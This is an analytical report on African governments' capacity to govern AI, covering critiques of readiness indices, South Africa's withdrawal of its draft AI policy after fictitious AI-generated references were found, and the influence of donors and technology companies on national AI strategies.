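Population alone doesn't explain low scores. Malta and the Maldives each have about half a million people, but Malta ranks 39th and the Maldives 143rd. Malta is richer, and its AI law and much of its digital policy come from the EU.

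The scores of small states also show a weakness in the index. Nauru and Tuvalu are among the smallest countries in the world, yet they score 41.71 and 39.47 on AI infrastructure, above Kenya (39.17) and Nigeria (39.10), which have large technology sectors. The small states' higher scores are unlikely to reflect the computing power and data that a government could use to test an AI model.

### Do global indices underrate African governments?

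Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* that global indices miss much of what African governments are doing. They focus on the 2022 edition of the Oxford index, which covered 52 of the African Union's 55 members. Stanford's AI Index covered 16.

Part of their argument concerns missing data. The open data indicator in the 2022 edition used a source covering 23 African states. Countries without data got a zero instead of a blank, which lowered their scores. Another indicator measured engineering education by a world university ranking in which the only African universities were South African and Egyptian. A rival ranking of the top 1,000 institutions, based on publications and similar measures instead of surveys, included universities from five African states.

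Diallo and colleagues are right that missing data should not be recorded as zero, but any one such zero has a limited effect. The 2022 edition had 39 indicators, and if all were weighted equally, an undeserved zero would lower a country's score by at most 2.6 points. Sub-Saharan Africa scores about 12 points below the world average in the 2025 edition. Missing data could explain that gap only if it affected many indicators at once and the true values were high.

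The other part rests on four countries.

| Country | Rank in 2022 | What Diallo and colleagues found | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 57 | Good data score, but a data protection law with unclear powers to prosecute | 67 |
| Egypt | 65 | Low technology score despite new incentives for technology firms | 52 |
| Kenya | 90 | Low government score despite an AI task force and a ten-year digital plan | 68 |
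| Angola | 163 | Low score that matched its limited attention to AI | 141 |

Diallo and colleagues' findings support the claim that the Oxford Insights index underrates African governments only in Egypt and Kenya. They found the index too generous to Mauritius and thought it about right for Angola. Egypt and Kenya have since risen in the index, which fits their argument, but this is weak confirmation because Oxford Insights changed its method for 2025 and Kenya adopted an AI strategy that year.

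The Global Index on Responsible AI is a better test. An African organisation designed it and local researchers collected the evidence, so it should avoid much of the bias of global datasets. Africa still ranks last among the regions, 13 points below the world average. Global datasets may well exaggerate the gap between Africa and the rest of the world, but a gap remains in the locally collected evidence.

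Coverage has improved too. The 2025 Oxford index includes 54 African Union members, all but the Sahrawi Republic. But the world map of data centres in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has no data for many African countries.

Diallo and colleagues propose new indicators, including how fast a country adopts technology, how active its lawmakers are on AI, and its level of economic development. Measuring the speed of adoption is an improvement, since it can show progress that a low starting level hides. Measuring lawmakers' activity would have assessors read more government publications, which would reward intentions even more than the present indices do. Allowing for economic development would help a donor judge how hard a poor government is trying, but only the government's actual capacity matters to a company deciding whether to obey the rules.

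### What surveys add

Surveys are another way to measure the gap. For *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) surveyed people online in Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia over about two months, with funding from Microsoft. They recruited through university networks and received 156 responses, 57.8 percent of them from Ghana. The largest age group was 18 to 24, with 69 people, and nearly two-thirds of respondents were men.

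Their main subject was AI education. On a scale from 0 to 4, students averaged 1.43 for involvement in AI coursework or research and 0.98 for taking part in AI activities. About half of the respondents said the cost of courses, certificates or materials was an obstacle, and 76 percent wanted internships and partnerships with industry. These answers are relevant to the supply of future specialists and suggest that many students who expect AI to change their field get little practice with it.

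Of the respondents, 69 percent were unsure whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, 17 percent said it did not and 14 percent said it did. According to the OECD's list, Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya and Zambia had all adopted one, so more than 80 percent of the respondents lived in a country with a strategy. A strategy probably has little effect on how university students and staff use AI if they don't know it exists.

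The survey can't support comparisons between countries because it included only about eight people from Kenya and about six from Zambia. Aryee and colleagues nonetheless interpret Zambian answers about computer vision as a sign of a possible national niche. They also did not aim to sample the officials who would write or enforce AI rules, so their results do not measure government capacity directly.

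The World Bank surveyed governments in 60 economies at all income levels. In low-income economies, 58 percent of governments named a lack of AI policies or guidelines as a barrier to using AI. Across the whole sample, 44 percent of governments' internal use of AI was by individual officials for occasional tasks, such as summarising documents. A ministry that uses AI this way gains little experience of checking a system's errors over time, which it would need to evaluate someone else's system. These figures are self-reported, and officials may not know, or may not want to admit, how their colleagues use AI.

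The OECD's survey of governments comes closer to measuring oversight. According to *Adopting and governing AI in government*, the survey covers oversight and advisory bodies and transparency in the use of algorithms. But it includes only OECD members and candidates for membership, and no African state is a member.

### What the indices leave out

None of the three indices counts a regulator's machine-learning specialists, the audits it completes or the orders that companies obey. One parliamentary question established the staff numbers of the EU's AI Office. The same question would work in most parliaments, and the answer would reveal more about a government's ability to evaluate AI than its policy capacity score does.

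A useful set of figures would start with the number of technically trained staff working on AI oversight, the number of vacant posts, and how long staff stay. It would also include the number of AI systems the regulator had tested, the number of documents it had demanded and received, and the share of imposed fines it had collected.

Such counts can also mislead. A regulator that issues no orders may be idle, or the companies it supervises may be obeying the law. Complaints help distinguish the two. If borrowers have filed 300 complaints about automated loan decisions and the regulator has tested no lender's system, good behaviour by lenders is unlikely to explain the regulator's inactivity. Data protection authorities already receive complaints, so they could cheaply publish how many concern AI and what became of them. The Global Center on AI Governance, which already hires a researcher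 in each country it covers, could collect the figures for its next edition.

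## Why did South Africa withdraw its draft AI policy?

In April 2026 South Africa, which leads Sub-Saharan Africa on the Oxford index, withdrew its draft national AI policy 16 days after publishing it because the reference list included academic articles that do not exist. The minister and his officials then had to explain themselves to Parliament. Their answers show in some detail how a government with more money and specialists than most in Africa failed at writing rules.

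### What the draft proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies based its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) on an August 2024 policy framework and 32 submissions on that framework. Cabinet approved the 86-page draft on 25 March. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April for public comment until 10 June. The department called the draft a work in progress and deliberately left much of its wording open.

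The draft set out goals and institutions but left most of the binding rules for later. It planned a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority and an ombudsperson, according to *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper. An "insurance superfund" would compensate people harmed by AI where liability was unclear. The draft also proposed an AI safety institute, according to News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), the article that led to the withdrawal.

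DLA Piper asks who would have paid for the fund, and how the new bodies would have audited companies and enforced rules at scale. The draft left funding unsettled. Under its timetable, the government would start designing the institutions and securing funds in 2026/27, and implement everything still outstanding in 2027/28. The timetable also scheduled the policy itself to be completed in 2025/26, a financial year that had ended ten days before the draft appeared.

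### How many references were fictitious

The organisation Article One had already asked Malatsi for more time to comment, its representative says in GroundUp's *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*. On 24 April it wrote to him again and listed six sources it believed an AI tool had made up, according to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026). News24 published its own findings the next day.

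News24 checked all 67 entries in the reference list and concluded that at least six were fictitious. Of the five it described, one cited an *AI Policy Journal* that does not seem to exist. The other four named real journals, and editors at three of these told News24 that they had not published the article or could not find it. Such errors are typical of language models, which generate references by producing text that looks like a reference. They can give plausible authors, a real journal and exact page numbers for an article that does not exist.

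Six fake entries out of 67 is 9 percent. DLA Piper's figure is at least 10 percent, but it counts only academic sources, and News24 notes that some of the 67 entries were public submissions or did not claim to be journal articles. The two figures may well agree, since six would be at least 10 percent if 60 or fewer of the entries were academic sources. News24 could not rule out further fakes.

The department first said the draft had "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. But on 26 April, the day after the article appeared, Malatsi said the failure had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility and that he was withdrawing it, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by SAnews, the government news agency.

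The formal withdrawal took until June. Ministers announced Cabinet's agreement on 5 June, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports. The official notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), took effect on 12 June, two days after the comment period had closed. The withdrawal changed little for companies. The 2024 framework still stands and the personal data law still applies to AI tools, according to another law firm's note, Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*.

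### How the department explained it

Malatsi first said that someone had probably included AI-generated citations without checking them. He and the department's most senior official, director-general Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, gave a fuller account to Parliament's communications committee on 26 May. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports the hearing at length. Jordan-Dyani said that two officials, by then suspended, had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone.

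She also traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background material. When the committee's chairperson, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, asked whether the fictitious references had come from Chile, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm this because the investigation was still under way.

The Chilean explanation does not fit the references well. All five titles that News24 printed are about Africa, and four name South Africa, such as "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa". A Chilean document would have little reason to cite them. An AI tool more likely invented them while officials were translating, adapting or editing text, which fits the officials' admission that they used ChatGPT. But they admitted only to editing with it, and the accounts of the hearing do not establish who added the references or when.

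By September the minister's account was simpler, and Whitehead (2026) quotes it in the headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. In the same week, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quoted him as saying that his office had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. Both statements can be true if his office challenged the proposals but did not check the sources.

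### Which checks failed

The draft passed through at least four stages before the public saw it.

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Drafting | Officials edited with ChatGPT and did not disclose it |
| Source checking | Nobody looked up each reference |
| Review by the department and minister | Reviewers saw no warning about AI use or unverified sources, and had no system for detecting either |
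| Cabinet | Ministers approved the draft for publication |
| Public comment | Article One and News24 found the fakes in about two weeks |

The department's review depended on drafters reporting their own shortcuts. According to ITWeb, Malatsi told MPs that draft documents sometimes carry a note saying that the references are unverified, but the AI policy draft did not. Reviewers apparently took the missing note to mean that the references had been checked. Malatsi accepted that the department needed safeguards that would work even when officials did not disclose using AI.

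Cabinet could refuse to consider a policy unless a named official has signed a statement that every source exists, since ministers can't reasonably be expected to look up footnotes themselves. It evidently had no effective safeguard of this kind, because it also approved a Home Affairs white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees that contained fake references. MyBroadband reports that News24 found more than 100 of them. Some had mismatched authors, titles, dates or links, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026).

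Home Affairs also suspended two officials but defended its white paper, arguing that the text never cited the listed sources and that these sources did not affect the proposed reforms. It hired a law firm to review every policy document the department had produced since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Readers of a policy reasonably assume that its references are the evidence behind it. If a department can delete a source without changing any proposal, the source did not shape the proposals. This weakens the argument that fake sources do no harm to a policy's substance.

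Party politics confused the question of who was responsible. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance, and the African National Congress (ANC), which also sits in Cabinet, called the affair a catastrophic failure of his department's leadership. MyBroadband points out that the ANC's own ministers and President Cyril Ramaphosa had also approved the draft.

### Too few staff, poor procedure or careless use of AI?

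The minister himself gave the best evidence of a skills shortage. When discussion at the May hearing turned to whether the government had the capability to lead policy on a field that moves as fast as AI, he said, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

The draft's early pages support him. The department cited a paper on predicting share prices in Nepal to support the claim that machine learning helps decision-making in healthcare, finance and digital markets. It cited a paper on forecasting electricity use for its definition of machine learning. Even if both papers are real, a machine-learning specialist would have replaced them with standard references in a few minutes.

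A lack of expertise does not explain the fake references, because checking whether an article exists takes only a search engine and a little time. One person spending ten minutes on each could have checked all 67 references in about eleven hours, and the process had been running since 2024. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24, checked three and found that none existed.

The officials involved may have been experienced. MyBroadband relays a newspaper report that the investigation focused on two senior officials, one of whom had worked at the department since 2012. The department did not name the people it suspended, so this is unconfirmed.

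Careless use of AI played a part. Anné Verhoef, who directs an AI centre at North-West University, told News24 that including fictitious sources indicates irresponsible use. But carelessness explains only how the references got into a draft. Officials everywhere now use these tools, some carelessly, and a department that checks its documents will catch most of the resulting errors. Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani made a similar point in May, saying that the problem was undisclosed use and missing verification, not the use of AI itself.

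Poor procedure is therefore the best-supported explanation. It explains why six fakes went unnoticed at several stages, and why the same thing happened in another department with different staff. Malatsi told Parliament that he had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", which is fair, but a good system would have made up for the people's mistakes.

This is still a weakness in state capacity, which depends on routines as well as on the number and talent of staff. It is also one of the cheapest to fix, which matters for governments much poorer than South Africa's. But those governments may find it harder to discover the problem. South Africa found out because it published the draft for comment and a news organisation had reporters available to check 67 references. A ministry that adopts a strategy without publishing a draft could leave invented sources in it for years.

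### What the government did next

The department set up a panel of seven experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. The others come from universities, law firms, the National Planning Commission and a state research council. The department says the panel only advises, while a team of officials does the redrafting (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*). The panel is to judge whether the draft's positions are sound, propose changes, and say at the end whether the new text reflects its advice.

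One of the panel's tasks is to recommend real sources to replace the fictitious ones. This is a poor way to repair the evidence, because looking for a paper to support an existing sentence tends to leave the sentence unchanged, regardless of the research findings. The panel can avoid this by using its power to recommend removing whole sections.

Panel members are unpaid, and the department covers only their logistics. Malatsi hopes they will pass on skills to his officials. Some of that may happen, but the experts have other jobs to return to, and neither Moonstone nor Mzekandaba mentions new permanent posts for AI specialists in the plan. The panel could therefore improve this policy without making the department better at writing the next one. ITWeb reports that MPs questioned how the minister had chosen the panel and asked why he had not held a wider meeting of interested groups.

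The disciplinary cases could reduce the department's capacity. If the two suspended officials were its main AI policy staff, it had to restart the work without the people who knew it best. MPs worried that the officials would be scapegoats for failures higher up, which Jordan-Dyani denied. Suspending people who admit to using ChatGPT may also lead their colleagues to hide their own use.

New rules on AI use are the reform most likely to last. Moonstone reports that the department was developing rules that would require officials to disclose AI use and validate its output, and would make clear who is responsible for the result. It was also working with the National School of Government, which could extend the approach across the civil service. These rules would address the cause of the withdrawal if someone checks references even when officials disclose no AI use.

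### The redraft

In May the department planned to take a new draft to Cabinet in November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. Malatsi still aimed to finish the policy by the end of the financial year in March, which was never realistic. If the public again had 60 days to comment on a draft published in early January, the comment period would close in early March, leaving about three weeks to read the comments, revise the text and return to Cabinet.

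The plan soon slipped. By late October, the draft was due to go to Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). A final policy is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, in the financial year that the withdrawn draft had set aside for full implementation.

The policy's contents may change as well. The withdrawn draft would have added several new regulators, but in July Sangoni-Diko said that her committee considered the existing ones sufficient if they coordinated better (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*).

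In November, the officials rewriting the policy told the committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a separate AI Act at the time. Parliament had obtained most of what is known about the first draft's failure, but it now had little to examine, though a department may have good reasons not to discuss a text that Cabinet has not seen.

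The new draft will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. The panel adds a check that the first draft lacked, but outside readers, who found the fake references last time, will again see the text only after that approval.

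## What happens when outsiders help write the policy?

Many African governments have had outside help with their AI strategies. UN agencies, foreign aid agencies, think tanks and technology companies bring money and expertise that a small ministry lacks. They also bring their own interests and habits, and it can be hard to tell afterwards who made the choices in a strategy.

### Who helps, and how

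UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, probably has the widest role. Its member states, including the African ones, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and UNESCO now helps governments apply it. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO. *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, a critical essay published by Just Security, reports that UNESCO also gave technical help with Zimbabwe's strategy of March 2026, and that an American foundation paid for that help.

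Chowdhury and Das report that GIZ, Germany's development agency, and UNESCO both advised Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) was apparently among the partners who reviewed Gabon's draft strategy in November 2026, since Whitehead's report on the review is tagged "UNDP". Some donors also fund the think tanks that comment on policy. France's development agency worked with Lawyers Hub in Nairobi on a report about how Africa and Europe could cooperate on AI oversight (TechTrendsKE, *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa's Growing Influence in AI Policy*, 2026).

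Think tanks help draft the policies. Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye of University College Dublin studied how Ghana and Rwanda made their AI policies. His summary for UCD, *AI policies in Africa* (2025), reports that Rwanda's ministry consulted the Future Society, a non-profit specialising in AI governance, and FAIR Forward, a GIZ programme. Just Security also lists the World Economic Forum among Rwanda's partners.

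Consultancies can influence a strategy without working on it. The references in Nigeria's final text, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), include material from PwC, KPMG, McKinsey and the Tony Blair Institute. (NCAIR is the government's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics.)

### The continental strategy, from request to adoption

The AU's strategy shows where an outside funder enters the process. In 2019, African ministers called for a common position on AI, a framework for building capacity, and a think tank to assess projects. In November 2023 they approved a conceptual framework that set out the main elements of a strategy. The AU's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, then told the Commission to speed up.

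The Commission's online consultations in April 2024 covered AI's benefits, its risks and ethics, Africa's capabilities, and international cooperation. The Commission had a full draft in May, so the drafters had a few weeks at most to use what they heard. The draft had fourteen action areas, and the adopted strategy has fifteen.

UNESCO helped pay for the drafting and sat on the task force that guided it, alongside AU bodies and the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The draft shows signs of UNESCO's involvement. The drafters describe UNESCO's recommendation as the first universal framework for the ethics of AI, and their list of abbreviations includes its two main tools for applying the recommendation, the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment. The draft also has a section on media and information literacy, a long-standing UNESCO subject.

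This influence is mild, since UNESCO sells no AI products and African governments had already endorsed its recommendation. But UNESCO has no experience inspecting companies, and a funder that had run a regulator might have asked for a chapter on enforcement.

### Companies in Nigeria's strategy

Most criticism of company involvement concerns Nigeria. Its communications ministry held a four-day workshop in April 2024 and released a draft that August, FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The government launched the strategy in April 2025. The September 2025 text lists 151 contributors, with one name repeated.

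| Organisation | People on the list |
|---|---|
| Data Science Nigeria, a local non-profit | 8 |
| Huawei | 7 |
| Microsoft | 5 |
| Meta | 5 |
| UNESCO | 4 |
| Amazon | 3 |
| NITDA, the government's IT agency | 3 |
| Google | 2 |
| Nigeria Data Protection Bureau | 1 |

The five foreign technology companies account for 22 of the 150 people on the list, or about 15 percent, while the data protection authority had one. Roughly a third came from universities. Just Security writes that Meta, Microsoft and Google helped create the workshop, but it does not mention Huawei, which had more people on the list than any of them. The list does not show what anyone proposed or what the ministry accepted.

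The Global Center on AI Governance also had a contributor on the list, and the researchers behind its index later praised the strategy. This makes the index a less independent assessment of the strategy than it appears, though it doesn't mean Nigeria's score is wrong.

Google's influence on the text is clearest in one passage of the 2024 draft. The ministry wrote that a strategy should rest on a national vision and that this was consistent with "AI Sprinters", a Google report for developing countries. It then listed the report's four recommendations: cloud-first policies with 100 percent adoption, national skills programmes, modern data systems, and regulation that enables AI. The next sentence is ambiguous but can be read to mean that these points guide Nigeria's strategy. Just Security and Chowdhury and Das both read it that way and note that a cloud-first policy would benefit Google's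 cloud business. It would also benefit rival cloud providers, including Huawei, Microsoft and Amazon, which all had people on the list.

The passage is in the draft's background chapter, not its implementation plan. In the same chapter, the ministry argued that locally developed AI suits Nigeria better than foreign models, so the Google report was one source among many, though an odd one for a government to feature so prominently.

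The best-known figure in this debate, Google's $2.1 million, did not pay for drafting the strategy. Chowdhury and Das write that Google committed the money to the strategy's development, but their source, Just Security, says it supports implementation. Google's own announcement, *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future* (Balogun), shows that the money came from Google.org, the company's charitable arm, and went to five non-profits. Two will bring an advanced AI curriculum into universities, one will run an innovation challenge for developers, one will teach online safety, and one will help public institutions with cybersecurity. *Nigeria Receives N3 Billion Investment from Google.org to Advance Digital Transformation* (Wolfenden, 2025) reported the grant on 1 December 2025, more than seven months after the launch.

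Google and the government also had other dealings. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026) lists a ₦100 million fund for AI start-ups that the government launched with Google, worth about $70,000 at the exchange rate in Google's announcement. Olomu's *Nigeria, Google unite to boost AI and digitise education* (2025) reports that the head of NITDA met the vice president for government affairs at Google's cloud business in July 2025, and that the two sides renewed their partnership. A company with a long relationship like this does not need to pay for a strategy to influence it, because officials who expect further grants and training have a reason to avoid offending the company.

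### Google's agreement with the African Union

The African Union Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google on 17 February 2026. Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, signed for the Commission, and Charles Murito, who runs Google's government affairs and public policy work in Sub-Saharan Africa, signed for Google (African Union, 2026). The agreement's five priorities are infrastructure, skills, research, start-ups, and "policy, governance, and responsible AI frameworks". Google also announced AI training for African officials and free access to its Gemini Pro and NotebookLM products.

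The AU adopted its continental strategy 19 months before the signing, so the agreement did not shape that text. It could shape the model legislation that the AU promised in the strategy and still has to write, which other governments may copy into national law. The AU's statement includes no sum of money and no description of what the partners will do on policy. There would be a conflict of interest if Google staff helped the Commission write rules for cloud and AI providers, because those rules would apply to Google. Public comments on a draft, which any company might make, would be little cause for concern.

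Google's competitors in this include Microsoft, which has promised $50 billion by 2030 for AI infrastructure and access in emerging markets, according to TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*.

### How a template travels

National AI strategies have a lot in common. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares 74 of them and finds support for national AI research in 71. The strategies use increasingly similar language and similar means of implementation, but differ more in how far they involve the public. Outside advisers cannot explain all of this similarity, because the sample includes EU countries, which do not depend on foreign aid. Governments everywhere read each other's strategies, but lower-resource governments also face several other pressures that make their strategies more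 alike.

UNESCO's readiness assessment uses a standard questionnaire that covers each country's skills and infrastructure, and whether it has an AI strategy and relevant laws, such as one on personal data. The shared questions make countries easier to compare, but each "no" easily turns into a recommendation. If a country's central bank inspects lenders well but the questionnaire doesn't cover bank inspectors, the assessor may overlook them and recommend a new AI office.

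The method came to AI from cybersecurity, where assessors have long rated governments against a "maturity model", a fixed sequence of stages. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) describes the AGILE Index as extending this approach, and argues that starting with institutions is becoming the default for AI, as it did for cybersecurity ten years earlier. Such assessments examine the state and rarely measure whether protection reaches households.

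Advisers also carry ideas from one country to the next. The Future Society supported three national AI strategies between 2020 and 2022, and Nigeria's ministry cited that work in its draft to show that wide consultation works. The ministry also described the method, which included expert sessions, ethical guidelines and an analysis of the country's strengths and weaknesses. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution sent a contributor to Nigeria's consultation. Advisers who have just finished one strategy are likely to reuse its headings in the next, and a ministry with a deadline is likely to welcome them.

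Donors' targets can also shape policy. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States and other partners pledged £80 million for AI in development, mainly in Sub-Saharan Africa. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) reports that one goal was to help at least ten countries draft sound AI laws. Okolo found few updates on the programme since then. No donor in these cases openly made its aid depend on a particular AI law. But an aid official who has to show ten laws has more reason to help ten countries produce similar drafts than to help three set up working regulators.

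Trade with Europe gives governments their own reason to copy EU data law. A European company may send customers' personal data abroad only with legal safeguards, and this is easiest where the European Commission has judged the country's law adequate. A government that wants call centres and data-processing work therefore gains from a data law like the EU's. *Data policies in Africa* (Ferracane and González, 2025) finds that 46 African economies restrict transfers of data abroad, mostly under rules made in the past decade, and that the EU model strongly influences the continent's rules on personal data.

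The trade argument is much weaker for AI. The EU AI Act applies to a product sold in Europe wherever its maker is based, and it has no procedure for declaring another country's AI law adequate. A Kenyan company that sells a hiring tool in Germany must meet the Act's requirements whether or not Kenya has a similar law. A government may still want such a law so that its companies face one set of duties instead of two.

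Trading partners sometimes apply pressure directly. Just Security reports that when South Africa tried to add American-style fair-use provisions to its copyright law, the US Trade Representative threatened to withdraw trade benefits worth $2.38 billion. An African government that drafts strict rules for American AI companies could face a similar threat.

### Which strategies show isomorphic mimicry?

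In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe governments that copy the outward form of a working institution without its ability to function. They call this isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless snakes that are safer because they look like venomous ones. For a while, the government gains legitimacy and often aid, and the donor can report a finished project, but there is less pressure to build something that works. They also warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving a weak institution such heavy tasks that it breaks down.

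A missing office does not prove mimicry, because new institutions take time to set up. Suspicion of mimicry grows when the office is still missing years later and the government still gets credit for having the form. The table applies this test to four countries that Chowdhury and Das describe and to Zimbabwe, which Just Security covers.

| Government | Form it adopted | Position by April 2026 | Isomorphic mimicry? |
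|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | AI Ethics Council, in its 2020 strategy | No council after about six years | Probably |
| Ghana | Responsible AI Office, in its 2023 strategy | No office; cabinet approved the strategy only in February 2026 | Probably, at least until 2026 |
| Rwanda | Responsible AI Office, after its 2023 policy | Office not yet open | In part |
| Bangladesh | Seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments and an oversight committee with court-like powers | Policy only months old | Too early to tell |
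| Zimbabwe | A promise of "computational sovereignty" | No set budget; strategy launched in March | Too early to tell |

Ghana is the most instructive case. The OECD counts its strategy as adopted in 2023, so for more than two years Ghana appeared on an international list of adopters with a strategy that its own cabinet had not approved. This may have been ordinary delay, but mimicry makes such delay easier to tolerate, because a government can gain international recognition for a strategy before giving it authority at home.

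Bangladesh runs the greatest risk of premature load bearing, which means giving institutions more work than they can yet handle. Its policy would have seven bodies start work, but its civil service staffs new regulators with officials on loan, and many of the main government databases cannot exchange data.

Rwanda only partly fits the description. It has not opened an office it promised, but it has pursued its own aims on data control, which a government copying for show would have little reason to do.

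### Do African officials steer the process?

Kwarkye argues that making AI policy is political and that, to a large extent, it reflects the interests of ministries and other institutions and their competing visions of the future. Ghana and Rwanda make a useful comparison because GIZ and UNESCO worked with both. If the advisers had written the policies, the two should look much the same.

Kwarkye calls Rwanda's attitude to global technology powers "defensive" and Ghana's "accommodative". Rwanda's government connects control over data with national security, a link Kwarkye traces to the country's history of identity-based violence. It works with partners that let it follow its own policy, and it concentrates on immediate problems such as rural healthcare and food security. Ghana's government presents AI as a way to attract foreign investment, welcomes partnerships, and hopes to make the country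 a regional technology hub by using AI across finance, transport, education and government.

Both governments otherwise took similar approaches, adopting the standard principles on privacy, bias and human rights and planning a Responsible AI office. Officials seem to have chosen the goals themselves and borrowed much of the institutional design from standard models. That is a sensible way to use advisers, but the borrowed parts are the ones that need specialist staff. Two countries are also a small sample, and Kwarkye thinks both will struggle to hold multinational companies to account.

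Nigeria gives his argument some further support. iAfrica reports that Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt have each identified dependence on American technology companies as a threat to their security and sovereignty in AI policies drafted since January 2025. South Africa did the same in the draft it withdrew. Nigeria's ministry had consulted staff from some of the companies it then identified as a risk, so those companies did not control the text.

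### European, American and Chinese influence

In *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (November 2026), Okolo, Abiero and Musoni compare the influence of outside powers across Africa, discussing the reach of EU law, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the international AI safety summits. The EU's influence comes partly from the "Brussels effect", by which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the European market is so large. The three also argue that African governments treat AI rules and data rules too separately, although each depends on the other.

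| Power | How it gains influence | What it mostly affects |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Market access, aid, laws that others can copy | The wording of laws, above all on personal data |
| United States | Cloud services, investment, company grants and advice | Strategies, skills programmes and the products in use |
| China | Data centres, mobile networks, power plants | The infrastructure that regulators have to supervise |

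Other research supports this rough division. The African research group Pollicy (2025) considers the EU the main standard setter for digital regulation in Africa, despite American and Chinese influence. *Africa is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, published by Tech Policy Press, contrasts the EU's power over market access with American and Chinese control of computing, capital and platforms. Okolo reports that Huawei has pledged over $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories. She also cites estimates that Chinese firms fund ten times as much new power capacity in Africa as the United States does.

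Europe also has its own interests as an adviser. Erforth, who draws on interviews and survey data from six African countries, describes the EU's export of its regulatory model as a strategic tool in its competition with American and Chinese companies and governments. But parliament can amend a borrowed European clause that doesn't work, which is far easier than moving a government's records out of one foreign company's data centres.

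Chinese influence raises particular security concerns. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) mentions a 2020 report that accused China of eavesdropping at the AU's headquarters, and warns that both American and Chinese companies could undermine African control over AI.

The Gulf states have joined the competition. In November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion plan for AI in Africa. Africa Confidential's *Who governs Africa's algorithms?* (2026) argues that the Gulf states, like Beijing and Washington, are buying influence through data centres while facing minimal regulation. Okolo worries that Russian and Emirati partnerships could strengthen authoritarian governments.

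Competition among suppliers also gives African governments choices. *Africa's Digital Edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026), a brief from the EU's own security institute, finds that governments want more suppliers and want more of the economic value to stay in their countries. A ministry that can turn to GIZ, UNESCO or a Chinese company has some bargaining power with each, if it has officials who can compare the offers.

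### When the help is worth having

Governments with the fewest staff have the strongest case for outside help. An adviser who has worked on several strategies can save a ministry months and warn it about clauses that failed elsewhere. A ministry with a dozen generalists would take a long time to write a workable definition of a high-risk AI system by itself. South Africa found that drafting without such help does not prevent errors.

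Shared norms also have value. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, from ECDPM, a European think tank on relations with Africa, recommends that African governments set their own priorities and adapt the parts of EU law that suit them. This is good advice, but following it takes people who can tell which parts suit their country, and lower-resource governments lack such people.

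The main drawback is that officials who receive a finished text learn little from it. When a lender challenges a clause in court, the person who understands why it is there may be working on another country's strategy. The evidence for this is mostly experience and argument rather than measurement. Chowdhury and Das, who worked in a bureaucracy that received such help, accept that GIZ and UNESCO have real expertise, but say that a borrowed structure still needs foundations. Help can also stop suddenly, as when the United States, which had supported many digital projects in Africa, dismantled its aid agency, USAID.

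The risk that outside help serves the helper's own interests depends on who is helping. The clearest example in *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*, Okolo's essay in the Pan-African Review, is from Brazil. In 2025, after lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google, the government removed content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category in its AI bill. Brazil has more regulators and lawyers than almost any African state. The evidence from Nigeria is weaker, because nobody has shown that a company got a particular clause added or removed. But companies have far more to gain from influencing policy when governments turn their strategies into laws, because strategies aren't binding.

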